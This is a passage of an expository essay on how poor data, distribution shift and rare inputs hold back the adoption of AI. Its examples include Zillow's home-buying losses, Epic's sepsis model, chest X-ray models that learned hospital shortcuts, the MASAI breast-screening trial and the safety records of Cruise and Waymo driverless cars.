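Other faults let bad work pass. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench and found that on about one in six, the automatic check does not distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. An audit that looks only at failed runs, like the automated one in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), will miss these tasks.

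### Data cascades

In 2020, Sambasivan and colleagues, all at Google, interviewed 53 people to study how data faults affect whole projects. The interviewees were building AI for uses such as health, farming, credit and conservation in India, the United States and four African countries. The researchers used the term "data cascade" for a data problem whose effects build up in later stages of a project. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more.

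The most common cause, which affected 54.7%, was that the physical world was messier than the training data. In one road safety project, the slightest camera movement could make the system miss traffic violations. Such problems took up to two or three years to appear, nearly always after deployment. Developers' decisions about data in fields they did not know well caused trouble for 43.4%, conflicting incentives for 32.1% and poor documentation for 20.8%. The shares overlap because some people met several causes.

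Three quarters of the developers had to collect data from scratch, and some said they had given up on AI projects as a result. This is some of the direct evidence needed to support premise 4, because it concerns projects stopped by errors or missing data. But the researchers did not report how many projects were abandoned for this reason. They recruited participants partly through personal contacts and deliberately chose difficult fields, so the 92% does not describe AI projects in general. The interviews also took place before firms could rent capable general models.

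### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, closed its home-buying business in 2021 after its price forecasts went wrong. It had begun buying, renovating and reselling houses in 2018, using an algorithm and human analysts to set its offers. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). That November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It wrote down their value by about $304 million and cut about a quarter of its staff. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found prices too hard to forecast six months ahead, and that the business needed too much capital.

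A model that learns from past house sales works only as long as prices keep moving much as they did before, and in 2021 they did not. A firm that uses forecasts to buy houses can also overpay even when the forecasts are right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. If the firm offers 5% too much for half of all houses and 5% too little for the rest, and owners accept only the high offers, it overpays by 5% on every house it buys.

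Investors who sued Zillow put much of the blame on its managers. The *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises their allegations. They allege that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup", in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7%. According to the investors, purchases more than doubled in one quarter, but Zillow also paid contractors less, many of them turned its work down, and unrenovated houses piled up. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the manual changes as a way to make the algorithm's prices more accurate. In August 2026 the company was still waiting to learn whether the Supreme Court would review the decision to let investors sue as a group (Real Estate News, 2026).

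The figures don't settle whether the loss came mainly from the managers' changes or from the forecasts. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home Zillow bought that quarter. Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, and 7% of that price is $28,000. If managers had added the full 7% to every offer, their changes would explain most of the loss. If they added 2% on average, the forecasts would explain most of it. The case is therefore good evidence that a firm will abandon a deployment when it cannot predict prices well enough, but weak evidence of how inaccurate the model's forecasts were.

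### Do general models make a firm's own data unnecessary?

Zillow and the developers of 2020 had to build models from particular records. A firm can now rent a general model already trained on an enormous amount of text, so some people conclude that data for a specific use no longer matter much.

For many uses, people can use a general model without supplying their own training data. Public text already contains many examples of polite letters and common code, and the user can judge the result by reading it or running it. General models also ease the shortage of rare examples. An insurer with only 20 subsidence claims can use a general model that draws on what surveyors and engineers have published about subsidence.

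However, a general model replaces only the training data. It still needs the firm's own facts, and the firm still needs correct answers to test it against. Public text does not show what a particular customer's policy covers. It also does not contain the readings that a particular worn machine gives before it breaks down, which depend on the machine's age and where the sensor is fixed. Some knowledge is not in any file, such as a senior claims handler's memory that a certain code meant something different before 2019.

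Work on company databases shows how much this knowledge matters. Many firms want staff to ask questions in ordinary words and have a model turn them into database queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) used an AI agent to find suspected errors in two standard tests of this task and human experts to judge them. They found faults in 52.8% of the 498 examples in one test and 62.8% of 121 examples in the other. One question was about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the person who wrote the answer used a column called "K-12", which also counts children in kindergarten.

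The people who wrote these answers made this mistake with the databases in front of them. A model that knows only the column names can easily make it too, and the number it returns will look plausible. The audit also counted ambiguous questions as faults, and an earlier audit had put the rate in the first test at 32%, so the exact share depends on who is judging. After Jin and Zhu corrected 100 questions, the score of one of the 16 agents they tested rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh place to first. Those agents date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but a firm needs a correct answer key to find out by how much.

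Facts also change while a system is in use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that most tests of agents use a frozen database and fixed documents, whereas firms move their databases, rename fields and revise documents. General models have therefore made AI much cheaper to start using, but have done less to cut the cost of keeping its information correct and showing that it works.

### What repair costs

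Repairing data is expensive mainly because it takes the same skilled people as the work itself. If it costs the insurer $20 to have someone judge a claim, judging 20,000 old claims again costs $400,000. Spread over 10,000 future claims, that is $40 each, about twice what the AI saves. Like other set-up costs, this cost weighs most on small firms and unusual uses. Ramesh Raskar of MIT told Communications of the ACM that large companies have more and better data to learn from and that the gap is widening.

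Software can narrow the search for wrong labels. In ImageNet, people had to check only 5,440 of the 50,000 images to find 2,916 wrong labels. At the same ratio, the insurer would recheck about 2,200 claims, which would cost around $44,000 with one reader per claim. But the software flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, so it is likely to miss a mistake that the clerks made every time.

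General models can also help find faulty examples. Jin and Zhu's agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, found 41.6% more of them in the first database test than an earlier team of human experts had. Between 83% and 89% of the faults it reported were real, so people still had to make the final decision.

A firm that rents a general model does not need to prepare training records and can concentrate on a good test. For example, if an insurer has two members of staff each judge 1,000 claims, it pays $40,000, and more when they disagree. It has to repeat part of this work whenever its policies or prices change.

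### What synthetic data can supply

Synthetic data are generated by software instead of collected from real cases. They are most useful when people know what a kind of case looks like but have too few records of it. Some of the developers Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed added noise to their training images so that their models would cope with bad ones. The insurer could generate a thousand differently worded versions of a burst-pipe claim and test an agent on them without risk to any customer.

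Generated examples need checking as well. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tests how customer service agents deal with emotional customers. People reviewed all 580 of its generated tasks and found that 101, about one in six, needed correction. Imitations of company software make tests repeatable, but *Agent-Diff* (2026) warns that they can leave out how the real systems behave.

Synthetic data also cannot supply facts that nobody has observed. The insurer could turn its 20 subsidence claims into 2,000, but if all 20 houses stood on clay, the new claims would probably describe houses on clay too. A model could do well on all of them and still fail on a house above an old mine. The generated claims would not show how often houses sink, either. The insurer has to wait for more claims or buy records to learn that.

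## Medical AI from test results to hospital use

Failures of medical AI are easier to study than failures of, for example, an insurer's fraud model, which the insurer can quietly switch off. Researchers often test medical systems after hospitals have started using them and publish what they find. This makes medicine a good field for studying whether poor data and distribution shift delay adoption.

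### The model that recognised the hospital

A model that reads chest X-rays learns from images (x) with known diagnoses (y). P(x, y) is the probability that a given image and a given diagnosis occur together. Distribution shift means that this probability differs between the training data and the place where doctors use the model. A new hospital may have other scanners or older patients, so its images look different. The disease may also be more common there. The same image may indicate a different diagnosis, as when a new virus causes shadows on the lungs that used to point to bacterial pneumonia.

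Some shifts are harder to correct than others. If a disease is more common than it was in the training data, engineers can often correct for this by adjusting the model's scores. New scanners may require new training images, and a new disease requires doctors to supply new diagnoses.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a model on images from two of them, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health, and tested it on new images from both and on images from the third, in Indiana. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new images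 from the two systems it had trained on and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

Part of the first score was unrelated to the lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's, so a rule based only on which hospital an X-ray came from would have scored 0.861. A network could identify the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Another network could distinguish X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department every time, and the researchers later learned that the two used scanners from different manufacturers.

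To test whether the model was exploiting such clues, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital:

| Pneumonia in the training images | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The shortcut made the model look better in tests and perform worse elsewhere.

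The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 nevertheless exaggerates how much worse the model did in Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, probably because it could no longer use the hospital an image came from as a clue to the diagnosis. The model therefore did about as well in Indiana as it had within each original hospital, and the 0.931 was misleading. The Indiana score is also uncertain, because only 39 images there had pneumonia. Either way, a hospital that wants to buy such a model can't tell from the published score how well it will work there, and has to pay for its own test to find out.

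### COVID-19 models that no hospital should have used

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers rushed to build models that could diagnose the disease or predict its course from chest images. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for such work from January to October 2020 and found 2,212 papers, of which 319 were relevant. Only 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review, which found that none of their models was fit for clinical use.

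Many of the faults came from the data. In 16 papers, the comparison group came from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. Anyone could upload images to many of the public collections, and nobody had confirmed that the patients had COVID-19. Some collections, which the reviewers called "Frankenstein datasets", combined others that already overlapped. One team tested its model on a collection that included images used to train it. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken from the front instead of the back, so a model could mistake the angle for a sign of severe disease.

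Of the 61 papers, 47 used test data only from the same source as the training data, which hides such faults. Many reported accuracies between 88% and 99%.

The review is strong evidence that bad data can make a whole group of models useless, but weaker evidence that bad data delayed adoption, because Roberts and colleagues assessed papers, not hospital use. Doctors already had a laboratory test for the virus, so they might have made limited use of even an excellent model.

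### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals put it to use before independent researchers had properly tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 6,971 patients (18%). Only 183 of the patients with alerts, about one in 38, had sepsis that doctors had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics.

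Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The fall in the score reflects poor labels as well as any shift between hospitals, and the study can't separate the two effects.

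Hospitals already using the model saw more alerts when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. Some of the increase may have been justified, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers did not measure accuracy.

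Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
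| Share of alerts that were right, if set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but its performance still varied between them. The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The comparison also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases there catches only about 42% of the total.

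### Why most alarms are false

A better model can still produce mostly false alarms if the disease is rare. Suppose 1 patient in 100 is ill. A test has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of ill patients, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of healthy ones. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are right. In general, with prevalence π, sensitivity s and specificity t, the share of alarms that are right is

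sπ / [sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π)].

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Catching every ill patient barely raises the share of alarms that are correct, because false alarms come from healthy people. The last row shows that distribution shift can lower this share even when a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a hospital moves the model from a specialist clinic, where 10% of patients are ill, to a general ward, where 1% are, the share drops from half to a twelfth.

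The formula closely matches the results for Epic's second version at Michigan. At 60% sensitivity, its specificity was 83%, and 4.1% of the patients in the comparison had sepsis. With these figures, 13% of alerts are correct. The share is even lower if every score counts separately, since the model produces a new one every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts for every true one on that basis.

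Whether this is too many depends on how much work it takes to check them. If 8% of alarms are right and each takes a nurse ten minutes, finding one ill patient takes about two hours, which is worthwhile if early treatment saves a life. But nurses who see eleven false alarms for each real one may start to ignore them, and then the system helps them find fewer ill patients than its test results suggest. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says that detection tools can also slow down radiologists, who have to work out which findings are real.

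### What regulators clear and hospitals use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,614 entries on its list of AI medical devices in September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list had just over 1,300 entries in December 2025, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). An entry means that a company may sell a device, but the list doesn't show how many hospitals use it.

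Figures for use are older and vary with the question asked. In a 2022 survey described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), 44% of 491 hospital leaders, radiologists and other staff said they used AI imaging tools on patients. By 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive models built into their record systems, most often to estimate risks to inpatients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that fewer hospitals, 31.5%, had built generative AI into their records in 2024, while another 24.7% planned to do so within a year. Doctors have adopted AI faster, with more than 81% using it in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, according to an American Medical Association survey covered in AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*.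 They used it mainly to summarise research and write notes.

AI has not made radiologists redundant, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that their average salary was $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for them was growing. Errors by AI could be one reason, but demand would also grow if doctors ordered more scans, or if AI took over only part of the job. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) covers a shortage of 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are the technologists who operate the scanners, and a model that reads images does not replace them.

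### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that imaging AI can work in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assessed each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists, and helped them find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The figures for cancers found come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

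| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The difference in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that AI prevents them. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

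High specificity makes screening for a rare disease workable. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in the MASAI trial, in which the AI group had 22 recalls and 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women. About 28% of recalled women therefore had cancer, compared with 8% in the invented example. At least one radiologist still read every image alongside the software, so the trial supports using AI to replace some second readings, but it cannot show what would happen if nobody read the images.

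The trial took nearly five years, from the first women joining in April 2021 to the final results in January 2026, partly because an interval cancer can take two years to appear. A screening programme that insisted on this evidence would have waited that long for a system that turned out to be good. Some programmes began using AI without waiting. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied AI that was already in use in Germany, where two radiologists also read each mammogram and radiologists are in short supply.

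### Notes that a doctor reads

AI note-taking has spread much faster than that. The software records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note, which the doctor reviews. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 American hospitals using Epic's records had adopted such a tool by June 2025. This probably overstates regular use, because it counts every hospital in a health system that was using or still installing the software, even if only some of its doctors had it.

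AI-drafted notes could save a lot of expensive work, since earlier research cited in the study found that doctors spend nearly two hours on paperwork for every hour with patients. The doctor has just heard the conversation and can check a draft quickly from memory. But checking becomes less reliable at the end of a long day, and a missing symptom is harder to notice than a wrong one. The study gives no error rates for the notes, so it can't show whether they are accurate or whether doctors find their errors easy to fix.

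Its other results suggest that errors were not the main constraint. After adjustment for other differences, adoption was 73.1% among hospitals with the heaviest workload per employee and 61.7% among those with the lightest. It was 70.2% among non-profit hospitals and 28.8% among for-profit ones. The software presumably makes similar mistakes in both types of hospital, so its error rate cannot explain that gap, though for-profit hospitals may worry more about the consequences of a mistake.

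### Payment, regulation, liability and workflow

Payment is the strongest rival explanation for slow uptake. MedScout, which sells market data, concludes that reimbursement determines which imaging tools become widely used, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). MedScout also says that hospitals short of radiologists buy AI to get through more scans, not to replace radiologists. If insurers won't pay for a tool, a hospital may reject it even if it makes no mistakes. But insurers may refuse to pay because nobody has shown that the tool helps patients, in which case doubts about its performance contribute to the payment problem.

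Workflow also affects adoption. In a Philips survey of imaging managers, published by their professional association, AHRA, 79% saw meaningful value in AI but only 13% described themselves as early adopters who used it broadly. The survey highlights budgets, integration with other systems and staff readiness as barriers. Philips sells imaging equipment, so it has a reason to present the obstacles as ones that better products and training can solve. Workflow problems can also include false alarms, since a tool that interrupts a radiologist with wrong findings fits badly into the working day.

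Regulation cannot explain why hospitals do not use imaging tools that the FDA has already cleared. It may matter more outside imaging, where the agency has cleared far fewer devices. Note-taking software generally needs no clearance as a medical device, which gave it an early advantage in adoption unrelated to its error rate. Fear of lawsuits is harder to separate from errors, because patients would have little reason to sue over a tool that never harmed anyone.

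### Fast and slow uses compared

Inaccurate tools can still spread widely. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals, although it missed most cases at the one where researchers checked. Epic already supplied the hospitals' record systems, and regulators judge hospitals partly on sepsis. Ignorance of the model's errors explains only its early use, because more than 100 health care organisations still used it in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. At that time, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version.

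Errors seem to play a larger role in what hospitals use predictive models for. Among hospitals with such models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% to 61% between 2023 and 2024, and for scheduling from 51% to 67%. The share using them to recommend treatments rose only from 43% to 45%. This may be because a wrong treatment can be harder to undo than a wrong bill. But billing software also brings in money directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of errors. Models were also already common in predicting serious illness, with 92% of these hospitals using them to predict inpatients' risks in 2023. Those predictions prompt someone to check on the patient, and a person still chooses the treatment.

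The fast-spreading uses thus have a person between the AI's output and the patient, but that person can catch more errors in some uses than in others. A doctor can correct a bad note in seconds, but a nurse who receives no alert has nothing to check, so the sepsis model's missed cases went unnoticed until researchers counted them.

Testing for distribution shift can delay a hospital's adoption of AI. Each hospital has to gather and judge its own cases and choose its own settings, and a small hospital spreads the cost over fewer patients. In 2024, 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds used predictive AI, compared with 96% of those with more than 400. Local testing can explain only part of this gap, because small hospitals also have less money and fewer technical staff for everything else. Small hospitals were also less likely to test their models for accuracy, which suggests that some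 skipped testing to save money, despite the risk.

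## Rare inputs and the case of driverless cars

A hospital that tests a model on 500 of its own patients will probably notice if a new scanner makes the model less accurate, but it probably won't find out how well the model works on rare inputs. One example is a patient whose heart is on the right side of the chest, since only about one person in 10,000 is born that way.

Rare inputs differ from distribution shift, in which the whole mix of cases changes. They also differ from inputs designed to deceive a system. A fraudster who finds a doctored photograph that gets past an insurer's software will send it repeatedly, so its past frequency does not predict its future frequency. A case can also be hard without being rare. Turning left across oncoming traffic is difficult for a driverless car, but a large fleet does it thousands of times a day, so its engineers have plenty of examples and can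 measure their progress, whereas they have few or no examples of a rare input.

Whether an input is rare depends on what the developers anticipated, as with the insurer whose training data contained no flats. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which people do every day.

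### The long tail

Suppose the insurer's customers send in 5,000 kinds of odd claim, and each kind makes up one claim in 100,000. Together they account for 5% of all claims. Engineers call this a long tail, after the shape of a chart that ranks the kinds of case from the most to the least common. If the insurer fixed one kind every working day, it would need about 20 years to fix them all, and each fix would raise accuracy by at most a thousandth of a percentage point.

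In practice, some unusual cases turn up every week and others once in a decade, and engineers tend to fix the frequent ones first. Progress therefore looks fast at first and slows down later, even if the engineers work just as hard. Anyone who extends the early trend in a straight line will expect the work to finish sooner than it will.

An organisation can estimate how much of the tail it has not yet seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and his wartime colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Sort N past cases into types and count the types that occur exactly once, N₁. The chance that the next case belongs to a new type is then about

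N₁/N.

If 400 of the insurer's last 10,000 customer requests are of types it has seen exactly once, the next request has about a 4% chance of being of a new type. This is because a request picked at random from the 10,000 has a 4% chance of being of a type not found among the others, and the next request is in much the same position as the one picked.

The estimate assumes that the mix of requests stays the same, and it depends on how narrowly the types of request are defined. The insurer has seen "water damage" many times, but if types are as narrow as "water damage from a neighbour's aquarium", many of them will appear in the log only once. The estimate also measures what is new to the insurer, not what will go wrong. A general language model may handle the aquarium request well because it has learned about aquariums from public text.

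Good results on common cases are weak evidence of how a system will handle rare ones. Suppose a system gets 99% of those 10,000 requests right. Its 100 errors might be spread evenly, or they might all fall among the 400 one-off requests, which would make it right on only 75% of those. If a kind of case comes up less than once in 10,000 requests, the test probably contains no example of it. A system can also do well on common cases by using a shortcut, as the pneumonia model did with its hospital markers, and the shortcut may fail in unusual cases.

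### How much testing is enough

If a system fails at rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

According to the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a failure.

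In a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 they suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also reports. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years. The website Driverless Future gives the same calculation for more frequent events:

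| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to show a rate no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Crash with an injury | 56 | 5.4 million |
| Any crash that police record | 201 | 1.5 million |

By 2016, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles, after several years of driving. Paddock said in a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety, and the RAND researchers urged the industry to find other methods. Developers now rely heavily on simulation, which lets them test thousands of versions of an unusual scene in a day, but only if someone has thought of the scene or a car has already encountered it.

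A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers can take far more. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists two earlier estimates of 5 billion miles, one from RAND to show a 20% improvement and one from Volvo to show a 50% improvement. The paper criticises these models for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are very few, and proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes. All such calculations assume that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will later drive, so a million miles in sunny suburbs provide no evidence about driving in snow.

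### Forecasts and what happened

Google reported in 2012 that its cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. By the rule of three, this record was compatible with a rate as high as 10 crashes per million miles, about five times the rate of police-recorded crashes for human drivers. It showed that the cars could handle ordinary driving, and over the next few years the industry based its forecasts on the assumption that they would soon handle unusual situations too.

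| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: a car without a steering wheel in commercial ride service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft's president, 2016: driverless cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | In 2021 people still drove nearly all Lyft rides |
| General Motors, 2017: its Cruise cars carry passengers in big cities in 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and GM gave up on robotaxis in 2024 |
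| Tesla's Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Google's project, which became Waymo, got furthest. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started on a small scale in Austin in 2024. Expansion then sped up. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the total at 14 cities in September 2026, after it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could hail a ride, and Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company had added that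 area within a week. Going from four cities to 14 in under two years would be very hard if Waymo had to learn a new set of rare cases from scratch in each one.

Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which projected a million a week by early 2026 if growth continued at that rate. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the figure was a little over half a million in November 2026. Rides had doubled about every five months up to April 2025, but only slightly more than doubled over the next 19 months.

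### Cruise's crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and moved the car to the edge of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is nearly always sensible, so a developer could test this rule many times without seeing it do harm.

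California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and said the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding its robotaxis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that this crash and Uber's in 2018 were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the programmes. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money that expansion would take. Cruise's lack of candour also mattered, because a regulator that doubts a company's reports cannot judge whether the next software update has solved the problem. The rare scene started the collapse, but Cruise might have survived if it had shown the whole video on the first day.

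### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes data on its cars' crashes and mileage and compares them with those of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injury or death.

A fair comparison requires several adjustments. Waymo has to report very minor contacts, whereas people often don't report crashes, so the company focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It also leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Finally, it raises the human figure for injury crashes on the assumption that drivers fail to report 32% of them. Without this step, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

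Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 that companies had sent to the federal regulator. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

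| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis, to June 2026 | IIHS, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars, all cities | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers, all cities | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | −82% | −81% |
| Waymo cars, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Difference | −90% | −76% |

The two analyses agree closely overall, even though their crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Much of that gap probably arises because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo adjusted its figure to the dense streets where its cars drive. The percentage for any one city is therefore less reliable than the overall result. When IIHS counted all crashes, not only those with injuries, it found that Waymo's rate was just 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where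 Waymo had driven very little.

Teoh and colleagues note that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. Critics also argue that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human bar far too low. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so past miles may be a poor guide to how safe today's cars are. He thinks robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

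Waymo's cars have driven nearly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but the calculation requires that there be no deaths over that distance. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where average drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes, but much weaker evidence that they have fewer fatal ones. Together, the two analyses make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than average drivers do.

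### Failures that crash statistics leave out

A driverless car can handle an unusual scene badly without hitting anything. In most of the United States, traffic in both directions has to stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo recalled its software in December by sending an update to every car. No child was hurt, so the incidents did not affect the injury figures.

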